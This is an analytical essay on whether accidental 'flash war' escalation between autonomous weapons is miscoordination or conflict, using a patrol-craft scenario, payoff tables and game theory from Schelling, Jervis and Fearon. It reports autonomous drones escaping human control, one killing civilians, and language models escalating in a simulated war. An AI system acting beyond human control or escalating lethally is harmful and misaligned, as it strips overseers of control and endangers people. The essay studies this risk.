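# Is accidental escalation between automated military systems miscoordination or conflict?

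## How automated forces could escalate by accident, and what the two labels mean

Accidental escalation between automated military systems is fighting that starts or spreads because the weapons of two rival forces react to each other without an order from either government. It is called a flash war when it happens faster than humans can intervene. Writers on defence took the name from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell steeply and recovered within a short time while trading programs sold to one another. The public record contains no flash war so far. Discussions of the idea draw on scenarios, the analogy with the stock market, and a handful of accidents that resemble parts of those scenarios.

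*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes two kinds of failure between AI systems that might fit such an event. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal, or nearly the same, and still fail to fit their actions together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them. Conflict in this technical sense includes overfishing a shared lake, and fighting alone doesn't qualify. It is unclear at first sight which label fits a flash war, which looks like miscoordination because neither government wanted it and like conflict because it is between armed rivals.

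Most writers define an autonomous weapon roughly as the US Defense Department did in the 2023 update of its directive on autonomy, as a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls this the most commonly cited definition, but notes that no definition is universally accepted and that autonomy comes in degrees.

### The patrol example

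Suppose rival states A and B each run autonomous patrol craft along the same boundary. The craft have a standing rule to fire back when an opposing craft launches a weapon. A craft takes two seconds to detect a launch, classify it and respond, but a human supervisor needs sixty seconds to notice the alert, work out what it means and give an order.

| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sunlight flashes off one of B's craft. A's sensor software classifies the flash as a launch and alerts A's supervisor. |
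| 2 | A's craft fires, which under A's rules is a reply. B's sensors detect a launch, correctly, and B's supervisor gets an alert. |
| 4 | B's craft fires back. |
| 6 | A's craft answers B's shot. |
| 8 to 56 | The two sides go on firing in turn, one shot every two seconds. |
| 58 | A's craft fires the twenty-ninth shot. |
| 60 | A's supervisor can give a first order, just as B's craft fires the thirtieth shot. |
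| 62 | B's supervisor can give a first order. |

The only malfunction was at second 0. After that, every craft followed its rules, and B's craft were never mistaken about anything. The delay also changes what A's supervisor has to decide. She could probably have determined whether the flash was a launch, but that hardly matters by the time she can act, because her screen shows fifteen launches by B up to second 58, and fourteen of them are real. If the rules let nearby craft join in, the fighting has also spread by then.

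Neither government ordered any of this, though both governments wrote the rules.

### Where the scenarios come from

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, described a scenario very close to the patrol example. In a severe political crisis, both sides believe that war could break out, and each has deployed swarms, large groups of cooperating drones, near the other's. The control software has a split second to respond to any sign of attack, either by evading or by hitting back before it loses the means to do so. A false sign would be enough to start an escalation. It could be sun glint that the software mistakes for a rocket flame, an unexpected move by the other side, or a simple malfunction.

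This account assumes little about sensors, only that one will err at a bad moment. Its stronger assumption is that at least one side has authorized its software to counter-attack, because a swarm that could only evade would not start a fight. Altmann and Sauer estimate human delay at up to a few seconds for communication and a few minutes for thought, so the supervisor in the patrol example reacts quickly. They also hold that no military could test or train for such an encounter in advance, and that the mechanism does not operate against an opponent without autonomous weapons. They were arguing for a ban, and by their own account the weapons were not yet operational at the time.

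As evidence that this can happen, they cite civilian algorithms that have already escalated in response to each other. In April 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers stepped in. The flash crash, which did real damage, is the better parallel.

The crash began when a single firm, hedging an investment position, used a program to sell about $4 billion worth of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Every minute the program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to the regulators' account in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, bought these contracts for about nine minutes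 and then spent three minutes selling what they held. Their selling raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. For another minute and a half the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves because too few other buyers were left.

Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading in the contract at 2:45:28 p.m. Trading resumed five seconds later and prices stabilised, as Drum (2010) recounted in *Mother Jones*. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. By then the stock market had lost roughly $1 trillion in fifteen minutes, according to Hammond and colleagues. They add that later research found that the high-frequency programs had not caused the crash but had made it worse.

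The shared mechanism is a feedback loop, in which a system's output comes back to it as input. The selling program responded to trading volume, and part of that volume was a reaction to its own sales. In the patrol example, A's craft respond to launches, and from second 4 onward every launch is a reaction to A's own fire. Neither system's rule distinguishes new information from reactions to the system's own actions.

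Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, has for years compared automated warfare with automated stock trading, emphasizing that war has no equivalent of a trading halt. Regulators can take a stock offline when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no such device, according to *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), a short summary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where he works. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, he said that there is no way to call a timeout in war. Altmann and Sauer explain that this is because an exchange can impose its rules on all its traders, while nobody has that kind of authority over states.

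Scharre worries that a military can test its own systems thoroughly and still not know how they will interact with the enemy's, a risk that does not depend on any particular sensor error. A soldier can work with an order like "defend yourself, but don't start a war" because soldiers understand what the order is for, but Scharre doubts that software would understand it the same way. He also imagines fronts where thousands of drones on each side respond to one another while humans, like coaches on the sideline, can change the general guidance but are too slow to intervene in a given exchange. He thinks this is several decades away. For now, he says, there is a narrow precedent in warships and air-defence batteries, which have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s, though crews have seldom used those modes in war.

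The phrase "flash war" is older than these sources. A 2015 article in Defense One warned that autonomous weapons could start one and recommended keeping a person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker". The article acknowledged that people also make lethal mistakes, citing the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner, but argued that a person can stop one tragedy from becoming a catastrophe.

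*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a more recent scenario that does not depend on a sensor error. States guard their borders with many millions of AI-controlled drones. Negotiating leaders want to look tough, so they tighten their defence policies and write their "red lines" directly into the drones' software. When one side crosses a line, for whatever reason, the other side's fleet attacks at once. The automated policies are small in scope at first, but the counter-attacks they trigger are excessive, and each one crosses a more serious red line on the other side. The escalation ends in a global war that kills almost everyone.

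Human delay also has a different cause here. Unlike the slow supervisor in the patrol example, the leaders in this story have time to see what is going on and would like to reverse it. They may still hesitate when they could act, because reversal is hard in practice and makes them look weak to their own public. That may be why Critch and Tsimerman classify the story as intentional killing by states rather than as an accident. Their principle is that when somebody intends to kill a few people and nearly everyone dies, the intention still counts. Writers who tell roughly the same story therefore disagree about whether to call it "accidental".

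All of these are scenarios. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, repeats the flash-crash comparison and introduces the military half of it with "we can imagine". Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three serving US officers, wrote theirs as a fictional history looking back on a limited nuclear exchange that American and Chinese leaders authorise in May 2024. Nobody in the story can say for certain what caused the exchange, and neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

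Real events up to the autumn of 2026 show only parts of such an escalation. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 a group of Russian drones, steered by onboard software and beyond their operators' control, attacked fuel canisters near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three civilians. The drones were acting autonomously in combat, but the other side had no automated system responding to them. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) mentions a US Navy test, with no adversary involved, in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. Officials say that people still decide whether to fire. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the Iran war, said that AI tools had cut processes from hours or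 days to seconds but that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

People may fail to intervene even when they have time, so speed is not the only problem. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American missile-defence system in automatic mode shot down a British aircraft and killed both people aboard. Hammond and colleagues write that the operators had one minute to override the system but chose to trust it. One minute is also how long the supervisor in the patrol example needs.

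### The limit that missile flight time sets

A good objection to the larger versions of this story, such as accidental nuclear war, is that faster decisions matter only when deciding is the slow step. In a nuclear exchange, the slow step is the weapon's flight, which takes 10 to 30 minutes for a ballistic missile and hours for a bomber or cruise missile, according to the figures in Altmann and Sauer. Software that can order retaliation two seconds after a warning gains its owner little if the warheads are still ten minutes away. Ten minutes is also ten times as long as the supervisor in the patrol example needs. A state that suspects a false alarm has good reason to spend that time checking other sensors, as happened during the Cold War. Early-warning systems on both sides mistook sunlight on clouds, and in one case a training tape, for an attack, and each time people double-checked and held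 back. Automation might even help, since more sensors of different kinds would expose a false alarm sooner.

The objection seems right, on the whole, about nuclear missiles. A state that fears losing its missiles in their silos may want to launch before the incoming warheads land, which leaves only a few minutes to respond, but that is still much longer than two seconds. The objection doesn't apply to weapons that arrive almost as soon as somebody decides to use them, such as cyber attacks, directed-energy weapons, and drones at close range. The patrol craft are in this group.

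The usual reply accepts the distinction but holds that a fast clash can contribute to a slow crisis. Suppose that two automated cyber-defence systems escalate against each other and one accidentally intrudes on a network belonging to the other state's nuclear command. That state's leaders have time to think, but with bad information they may take the intrusion for preparation for a first strike. Altmann and Sauer similarly argue that swarms could physically attack the antennas, sensors and command posts on which nuclear forces depend, and that the mere possibility would make both sides more nervous.

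This claim is weaker than the one in the most dramatic scenarios, and more believable. It also means that a large war growing out of a flash war would include a stage in which people made decisions. Whether such a war counts as miscoordination or conflict could then depend on the leaders' choices during their ten minutes as well as the craft's behavior during their sixty seconds.

### Payoffs, and three kinds of situation

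Both labels come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theory uses a number, called a payoff, to represent how good or bad an outcome is for one party. The payoffs that matter here are those of the principals, the states on whose behalf the craft act, because the craft have no interests of their own.

Situations differ in how the parties' payoffs line up. In a common-interest situation, all parties rank the outcomes identically, as two craft in A's fleet would if both were built to serve A. In a zero-sum situation, one party's gain is always the other's loss, as when two players divide a pot of money. In a mixed-motive situation, the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash, as when a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price. Hammond and colleagues consider nearly every real strategic interaction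 to be mixed-motive.

An outcome is Pareto-inefficient when another possible outcome would leave someone better off and nobody worse off. The outcomes that are not Pareto-inefficient make up the Pareto frontier. In a zero-sum situation every outcome lies on the frontier, because any gain for one party is a loss for another. The parties therefore have nothing to cooperate on, which is why Hammond and colleagues leave such situations out of their account of failed cooperation.

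For the patrol example, let the payoffs be these:

| | B holds fire | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds fire** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −10, B: −1 |
| **A strikes** | A: −1, B: −10 | A: −6, B: −6 |

The numbers are illustrative, not measured, and rest on three assumptions. If neither state strikes, neither loses anything. If only one strikes, it loses a little, in munitions and reputation, and the other suffers badly. If both strike, both suffer, but each loses less than it would if it were struck and did not strike back.

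At second 0 the two states are in the top left cell. At second 2 they move to the bottom left, where A has struck and B has not. At second 4 they move to the bottom right and stay there. Neither government chose a cell at any of those moments, but each had chosen its rule earlier, presumably without time pressure.

With these payoffs, war is not zero-sum. The combined loss is 0 if both states hold, 11 if one strikes alone, and 12 if both strike. No combination of strikes leaves either state with a net gain. Both states most prefer that both hold, but they rank the lone strikes differently, since each would rather strike alone than be the only one struck. The situation is therefore mixed-motive, although the states' interests overlap to an unusual degree. Each state does best to hold if the other holds and to strike if the other strikes, a pattern game theorists call a stag hunt.

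### What counts as miscoordination and what as conflict

Hammond and colleagues say that agents miscoordinate when they share a clear objective but fail to coordinate their behaviour to achieve it. In their definition, agents share an objective only if they have identical preferences over outcomes, like members of a team who win or lose together. Two people who both want a prize that only one can win have symmetrical aims, but they do not share an objective, because each prefers a different outcome.

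The patrol example does not meet that standard. A ranks its own lone strike second and B's lone strike last, and B ranks them in the opposite order, so the two states are in the same position as the people with the single prize, at least where lone strikes are concerned. But the end of the same passage relaxes the requirement, so that miscoordination can also occur where there is substantial common interest without fully identical aims. The example is two self-driving cars on one road. Each might gain a moment by overtaking riskily, but would lose so much more in a collision that their goals can be treated as approximately the same.

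There is no stated threshold for how much common interest counts as substantial. But if the two cars have enough, it is hard to see why the two states would not under the base payoffs, where a state that strikes alone does no better than it would under peace.

They define conflict more broadly than ordinary usage does, as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier. They acknowledge that other writers use the term more narrowly, and Jesse Clifton and colleagues have a rival definition. In the table, the bottom right cell, where each side loses 6, is Pareto-inefficient because both states would have been better off in the top left. The cells in which only one side strikes are also inefficient, since even the striker would have preferred peace. On these payoffs, every outcome that involves shooting is therefore a conflict, including a single stray missile that B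 let pass, even if nobody was hostile or meant to fire.

The two definitions therefore overlap. When parties have different preferences but a large common interest, their situation is mixed-motive, so its bad outcomes are conflicts. Those outcomes can also count as miscoordination because the common interest is substantial. The patrol example falls in this overlap. The overlap does no harm for most purposes, but classifying the patrol example as one or the other requires some further argument.

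Whether accidental escalation is miscoordination or conflict affects how to prevent it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict, because more capable systems may produce worse outcomes when the agents' aims are themselves the source of the trouble. They suggest addressing miscoordination with better communication, shared conventions and models of what other agents will do, and conflict with incentives, trust, bargaining principles and outside governance. A defence ministry that thought it was dealing with miscoordination would invest in better signals between the craft, but that might not address the cause if the problem was actually conflict.

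The paper's table of thirteen case studies includes some military cases, but the only case it lists under miscoordination is a driving experiment. Two language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) acted as drivers who had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right, the other on an Indian rule of pulling to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Nobody gains anything from blocking the emergency vehicle, so this is about as pure a case of miscoordination as one could want.

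Military escalation is listed under conflict, as is automated deterrence, where the main example is the Soviet Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the leadership was incapacitated. This is some evidence that the authors would lean towards calling accidental escalation conflict, but the escalation entry describes a different kind of event from the patrol example. It reports an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models played the governments of eight nations in a simulated world. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. Those models were choosing national policy, whereas the craft in the patrol example were replying to a flash under fixed rules after a sensor misled them.

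The same table lists the flash crash without a failure mode, as it does four other cases. It gives the crash only two risk factors: network effects, meaning that small changes can spread through connected agents, and destabilising dynamics, which include feedback loops. A likely reason for the missing failure mode is that traders are supposed to compete, whereas miscoordination and conflict are both failures to achieve cooperation that was wanted. This doesn't fully explain the table, though, because another financial case, in which AI agents learn to manipulate prices, is classed as conflict. The missing label also makes it hard to settle the question by analogy. Hammond and colleagues refer readers to the flash crash when they discuss rapid unintended escalation by military AI, but of the two they assign a failure mode only to the military case.

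They also allow that a flash war could be neither miscoordination nor conflict. They note that some failures among AI systems come from incompetence or vulnerability rather than from agents competently pursuing their objectives, and they discuss these under risk factors, not as failure modes. Software that mistakes sunlight for a rocket is incompetent in this sense, but the craft that then shoot at each other for a minute are following their rules correctly.

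## Why it may count as miscoordination

In the patrol example, both governments prefer peace to every other outcome in the payoff table, including an unanswered attack on the rival. A's craft fire only because their software wrongly concludes that B fired first, and B's craft fire only because their software correctly concludes that A did. If each side had known that the other was holding fire, neither would have shot. The main reason for calling a flash war miscoordination is that both states want the same outcome and each would do its part if it could count on the other, but a false belief leads them to fight.

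Something similar may have happened in July 1914. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2011) retell Henry Kissinger's account, in which the war plans of the time worked like a doomsday machine that made a general war more or less certain once any country mobilised, for whatever reason. Germany planned to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could finish mobilising, so Russia's mobilisation set off a German attack on France. Russia had told Germany that it was not the target, and in Kissinger's view neither had made a demand on the other worth even a local war. Baliga and Sjöström admit that such readings of history are subjective and that people will always disagree about them.

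### Reciprocal fear and the security dilemma

The classic form of the argument comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so he may shoot first.

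Schelling calls this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It assumes that each side would prefer no war to even a successful surprise attack, so neither has what he calls a "fundamental" reason to attack. Each side is tempted to strike first, but too weakly to act on that temptation alone, and each worries about what the other will do.

He also holds that the problem is logically equivalent to that of business partners who don't trust each other, which nobody would call a war. Each partner is slightly tempted to run off with the joint assets, and each suspects that the other is thinking about it. Their payoff table is the same as the armed rivals'. Sensible partners put two padlocks on the vault, one each, and if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. The comparison supports the miscoordination reading because an armed standoff can have the same structure as a partnership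 that is failing for lack of confidence.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) made the argument about states in general, starting from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, which gave the game its name. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but he will stay only if he expects the others to stay. He may doubt this because another hunter might not understand the situation, or might lack self-control when he sees a rabbit. If he voices this doubt, he makes matters worse, because the others will then expect him to leave.

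States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbours. Britain between the world wars needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. In the patrol example, A might buy faster craft so that they can answer an attack before B destroys them. B would then face craft that can attack it within seconds. This can happen even if neither state wants anything that belongs to the other.

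### How much trust peace requires

The base payoffs make it possible to calculate how confident each state has to be. Let *p* be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will hold fire. If A holds, it loses nothing when B holds and 10 when B strikes, so its average loss is 10(1 − *p*). If A strikes, it loses 1 when B holds and 6 when B strikes, an average of *p* + 6(1 − *p*). Holding is the better choice when

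10(1 − *p*) < *p* + 6(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* > 0.8. A should therefore hold only if it thinks the chance that B will hold is at least 80 per cent. At exactly 80 per cent the two choices are equally good, with an average loss of 2.

In a footnote, Schelling gives the general rule, which is to compare the extra loss from attacking by mistake with the extra loss from holding by mistake. Here, if A attacks by mistake, it loses 1 instead of nothing. If it holds by mistake, it loses 10 instead of 6, a difference of 4. A can therefore hold as long as the odds that B will strike are no more than 1 to 4.

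Those odds are hard to meet. Suppose A's software assigns a 75 per cent probability to the flash being sunlight and 25 per cent to its being a launch. If it has to choose at once, and if B will otherwise hold, firing is the better choice on these payoffs. The error that starts a flash war could therefore be a sensible response to moderate doubt, under payoffs that make waiting risky.

Once the fighting starts, the same numbers give each state a reason to continue. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Peace is an equilibrium here, because a state that broke it would lose 1. Mutual striking is also an equilibrium, because if A stopped firing while B continued, A would lose 10 instead of 6. Yet both states would be better off if they stopped together.

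The 80 per cent figure depends heavily on how bad it is to hold while the other side strikes. The table varies that loss and keeps the other base payoffs fixed.

| Loss from holding while the other strikes | Chance of the other side holding that makes it worth holding | Chance of an attack that makes it worth striking |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | above 50% | above 50% |
| 8 | above 67% | above 33% |
| 10 (base payoffs) | above 80% | above 20% |
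| 15 | above 90% | above 10% |
| 25 | above 95% | above 5% |
| 105 | above 99% | above 1% |

If the loss is below 6, the amount each side loses when both strike, neither side ever has a reason to strike. This fits Jervis's claim that fear of this loss drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive a surprise attack has what he calls "a margin of time and error", so it can wait to see what the other side has done instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger. The patrol craft would have this margin if they could take a hit and still return fire, or if there were reserves out of the enemy's reach. The danger is greatest for forces that are lethal if they shoot first but can't fight back once they are hit.

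The loss that counts is the one a government expects, and the government may be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a dispute over whether AI could help one state find and destroy another's submarines and mobile missile launchers. It adds that worries about this, even if unjustified, might make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis.

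How sure a state must be that the other will hold also depends on how much it loses by striking alone. If that loss fell from 1 to 0.1, the state would need to be about 98 per cent sure before holding made sense.

### How small doubts can undo restraint

If both states know the payoff table, and each knows that the other knows it, each can see that the other has no reason to strike. It is then unclear why either would drop below 80 per cent.

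Schelling asked whether fear of attack could feed on itself between two players who calculate, as in the popular account where he thinks that we think that he will attack. His first answer was no. He gave each player a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or because somebody sends off the force by mistake, and found that the danger either stays at the level of that known chance or jumps to certainty. On the base payoffs, suppose everyone knows that each side's craft have a 15 per cent chance of firing by accident. That is below the 20 per cent limit, so both states hold, each can see that the other will, and thinking about the other side's fear adds no danger. If the known chance for A's craft is 25 per cent, B has good reason to strike, A can see this, and both strike for certain.

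His result depends on both sides knowing the chances and the payoffs. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) drops that assumption. In its model, each government knows its own costs and benefits of acquiring new weapons but has only a rough idea of the other's. Both almost certainly prefer that nobody arms, but there is a tiny chance that one of them wants to arm whatever the other does. Under some conditions, that chance is enough to make an arms race the only equilibrium.

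Suppose A and B could each be any of twenty equally likely kinds of state, and each knows only its own kind. One kind, a hawk, gains from striking first. The other nineteen would lose 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.9 by striking alone, an average of 1, as in the base payoffs. Each of these nineteen loses 5 more than this if both sides strike, and loses 10 if it holds while the other strikes.

The hawk strikes whatever it expects the other side to do, so every state faces at least a 5 per cent chance of attack. With these payoffs, a state prefers to strike when its loss from striking alone is less than five times the chance that the other side strikes. Five times 5 per cent is 0.25, so the kinds that would lose 0.1 or 0.2 also strike. Three of the twenty kinds now strike, which raises the chance of attack to 15 per cent. Five times that is 0.75, so the kinds that would lose up to 0.7 strike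 too. Eight kinds now strike, and the chance of attack is 40 per cent. Five times that is 2, which is more than any state would lose by striking alone, so every state strikes, including those that would much prefer peace.

The chain starts from a doubt of one in twenty, well below the 20 per cent that a state with the base payoffs could tolerate. It doesn't require a hawk. The numbers are the same if all nineteen peaceful kinds have a 5 per cent chance of firing because of a faulty sensor. The argument may therefore fit automated forces better than the governments it was first written about, since the initial doubt can be about machinery and nobody has to suspect anyone of wanting a war. Governments can go through the reasoning months in advance, when they decide how readily their craft should shoot, so none of it has to take place in the two seconds before a craft fires.

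The chain needs a range of kinds of state between the hawk and the state with the base payoffs. If B had a 5 per cent chance of being a hawk and otherwise had the base payoffs, A would face a 5 per cent risk and hold. Baliga and Sjöström make the same point about an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which states were either greedy or security-seeking and a few greedy ones did not frighten the rest into arming.

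Another family of models, called global games, reaches a similar result from a different kind of doubt. Both sides estimate the same fact, and their estimates differ slightly. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008), that fact is the value of peace. Suppose that each government strikes if its estimate falls below some cut-off. A government whose estimate is right at the cut-off has to assume that its rival's estimate is about as likely to be below the cut-off as above it, so it sees even odds of an attack. On the base payoffs, holding at even odds loses 5 points on average and striking loses 3.5, so this government would strike, which means that the true cut-off must be higher. The same reasoning pushes the cut-off up until peace is worth 3 points more than in the base payoffs. For A and B, peace is worth less than that, so both strike, however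 accurate their estimates are.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel explain this by comparing two incentives. The predatory incentive is what a state would gain by attacking a peaceful rival, and the pre-emptive incentive is what it would gain by attacking a rival that is attacking anyway. When everything is common knowledge, only the predatory incentive matters, and peace can last because a state would lose 1 by breaking it. When states have slight private doubts, both incentives matter, and peace between equals survives only if that loss is larger than the pre-emptive gain. Here peace does not survive, because the loss is 1 and the gain is 4.

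More powerful weapons can therefore deter and destabilise at the same time. Suppose that heavier weapons raise the loss from a lone strike from 1 to 2, the loss when both strike from 6 to 8, and the loss from holding under attack from 10 to 20. A state now loses more by breaking the peace, but the confidence it needs that the other side will hold before it holds too has risen from 80 to about 86 per cent.

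These are theorems about very careful reasoners, and their numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Rival navies and air forces meet regularly without shooting, which suggests that real payoffs favor restraint more than these do, or that governments don't follow the reasoning this far. The spiral in the arms-race model also depends on the two sides not talking first. Baliga and Sjöström show that if hawks are rare enough, exchanging messages beforehand can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero. The models do establish that two states can end up at war even though neither wanted it and neither reasoned badly. Doubts that both sides can see may be less dangerous. The handbook chapter *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2024) contrasts public misperceptions, which eventually lead to cooperation, with private ones, which lead to conflict traps. A's misreading at second 0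 was private, since B had no way of knowing what A's software had registered.

### Whether the label fits

Accidental escalation does not count as miscoordination on Hammond and colleagues' strict definition, because A and B rank the lone strikes differently. The hunters in the stag hunt likewise disagree about who should get the rabbit, just as A and B disagree about who should strike alone. Jervis writes that all the hunters "have the same preference order", but he lists the outcomes from each hunter's own position, so "I chase a rabbit while the others stay" comes second for everyone. Accidental escalation can therefore count as miscoordination only on the looser definition, which requires substantial common interest.

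Defenders of the label "miscoordination" can reply that it only requires the two states to agree on the best outcome. Neither state would settle for its second choice if it could have its first, so their disagreement about second choices does not matter. The agreement also matters in practice, because nobody has to bribe or threaten either state into wanting peace, and each only needs to be confident about the other. Schelling had something like this in mind when he described measures against war as "military collaboration with potential enemies" in an essay that appeared in *Dædalus* (the commonly available printing is Schelling 2005).

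I think the reply is right about the remedy but wrong that the disagreement is idle.

Under the base payoffs, if each state cared about the other's losses as much as its own, A would do best to hold whatever it expected B to do. The combined loss would be 0 if both held, 11 if only one struck and 12 if both struck. The 80 per cent threshold would disappear, and so would the spiral. Two craft from the same fleet would have no reason to go on shooting after one hit the other by mistake. A mistaken shot turns into an exchange of fire only because each state counts its own losses rather than the combined loss, which is where their rankings of the outcomes differ.

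In the patrol example, conflict and common interest are inseparable because the shared wish for peace and the fear of being the only victim come from the same four cells of the payoff matrix. In a later preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalls a former British defence minister who visited him and who had always known that conflict and common interest could coexist, but had assumed they were separable until he read the book.

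Confidence is also harder to provide than the reply suggests. In later work, Baliga and Sjöström link the fear of a first strike to the lack of anyone to enforce a peace treaty, so that even a state that only wants security may attack.

Schelling's own chapter contains a further difficulty, which appears when he turns from the decision to attack to the design of warning systems. A's engineers have to decide how much evidence of a launch their software needs before it fires. If they require less, the craft will miss fewer real attacks but fire at more harmless flashes. This puts B in greater danger of attack, so B will usually require less evidence too, which gives A a reason to lower its requirement again. Schelling calls this "the rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness" on meeting the burglar. It brings back the mutual aggravation that his calculating players had avoided.

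He classes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would be safer with less sensitive systems, but each has a reason to make its own more sensitive. If the two are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical systems, their best bargain is to have no warning system at all. This would be hard to enforce because neither side can see how the other has set its software. Two states can therefore be in a stag hunt over whether to fight and in a prisoner's dilemma over how sensitive to make their sensors, so the miscoordination label fits the fighting better than the earlier design of the systems.

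Calling accidental escalation miscoordination also assumes that governments recognise peace as the best outcome, which they don't always do. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, and concluded in favour of building, without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

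The exchange of fire itself can therefore fairly be called miscoordination in the looser sense, provided that a lone strike leaves the striker worse off. In the base payoffs, a lone striker loses 1, and the worst possible loss is 10. If destroying the rival's craft were worth 2 points to the attacker, a lone strike would bring a net gain of 1, and each state would do better to strike no matter what it expected the other to do. Baliga and Sjöström qualify their own model in the same way. They say that when the advantage of striking first is large, the game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, and talking beforehand no longer helps.

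## Why it may count as conflict

A flash war may count as conflict, in the technical sense, because both governments accepted some risk of it to gain something from the other or to avoid losing something to it. The first shot in the patrol example is an accident, but months earlier each government had decided to station armed craft beside the other's and let them fire without asking permission, despite the chance of a sensor error. Two states with nothing to fight over would have had no reason to take that chance.

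### Why states fight wars that cost both of them

Both states prefer peace and would be worse off fighting, so anyone who takes this view has to explain how their own calculations could still lead them to war. The political scientist James Fearon gave what has become a standard explanation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He pointed out that war is costly, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it ends in. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from reaching that agreement.

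Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. On average, each state would win $50 and so gain $30 after the cost of war. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if A would win with probability *p*, and war would make A lose a share *a* of the prize's value and B a share *b*, both do better than war with any split that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

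The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes look indivisible, such as the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon replies that states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, and that Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that the problem with indivisible prizes is really that states can't commit themselves to a deal.

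War is therefore Pareto-inefficient, and so a conflict on Hammond and colleagues' definition, even when leaders start it on purpose and expect to win.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why states miss such bargains. One is that states have private information and a motive to lie about it. Suppose that A demands a share of the $100 and B can accept or fight. War is still worth $30 to A, but A doesn't know what it would cost B. The chance that it would cost B $20 is one in four, and in that case B will fight unless it is left with at least $30. Otherwise the cost is $40, and B will settle for $10. A can safely demand $70. If it demands $90 instead, it has a three in four chance of getting $90 and a one in four chance of a war worth $30, for an average of $75. Because the larger demand has the higher average, A accepts a 25 per cent risk of a war that neither state wants.

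B could try to prevent this by telling A that war would cost B only $20. But B would gain by saying so even if the true figure were $40, so A learns nothing. Fearon sees the same problem in the events of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say this whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

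States may also have to hide information because revealing it would make it less useful. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more about both armies. Russia might have compromised had it known what Japan knew, but it had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could have ruined its war plan by explaining it. Similarly, A could lose its advantage if it showed B its software to prove how fast its craft were.

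The other reason is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

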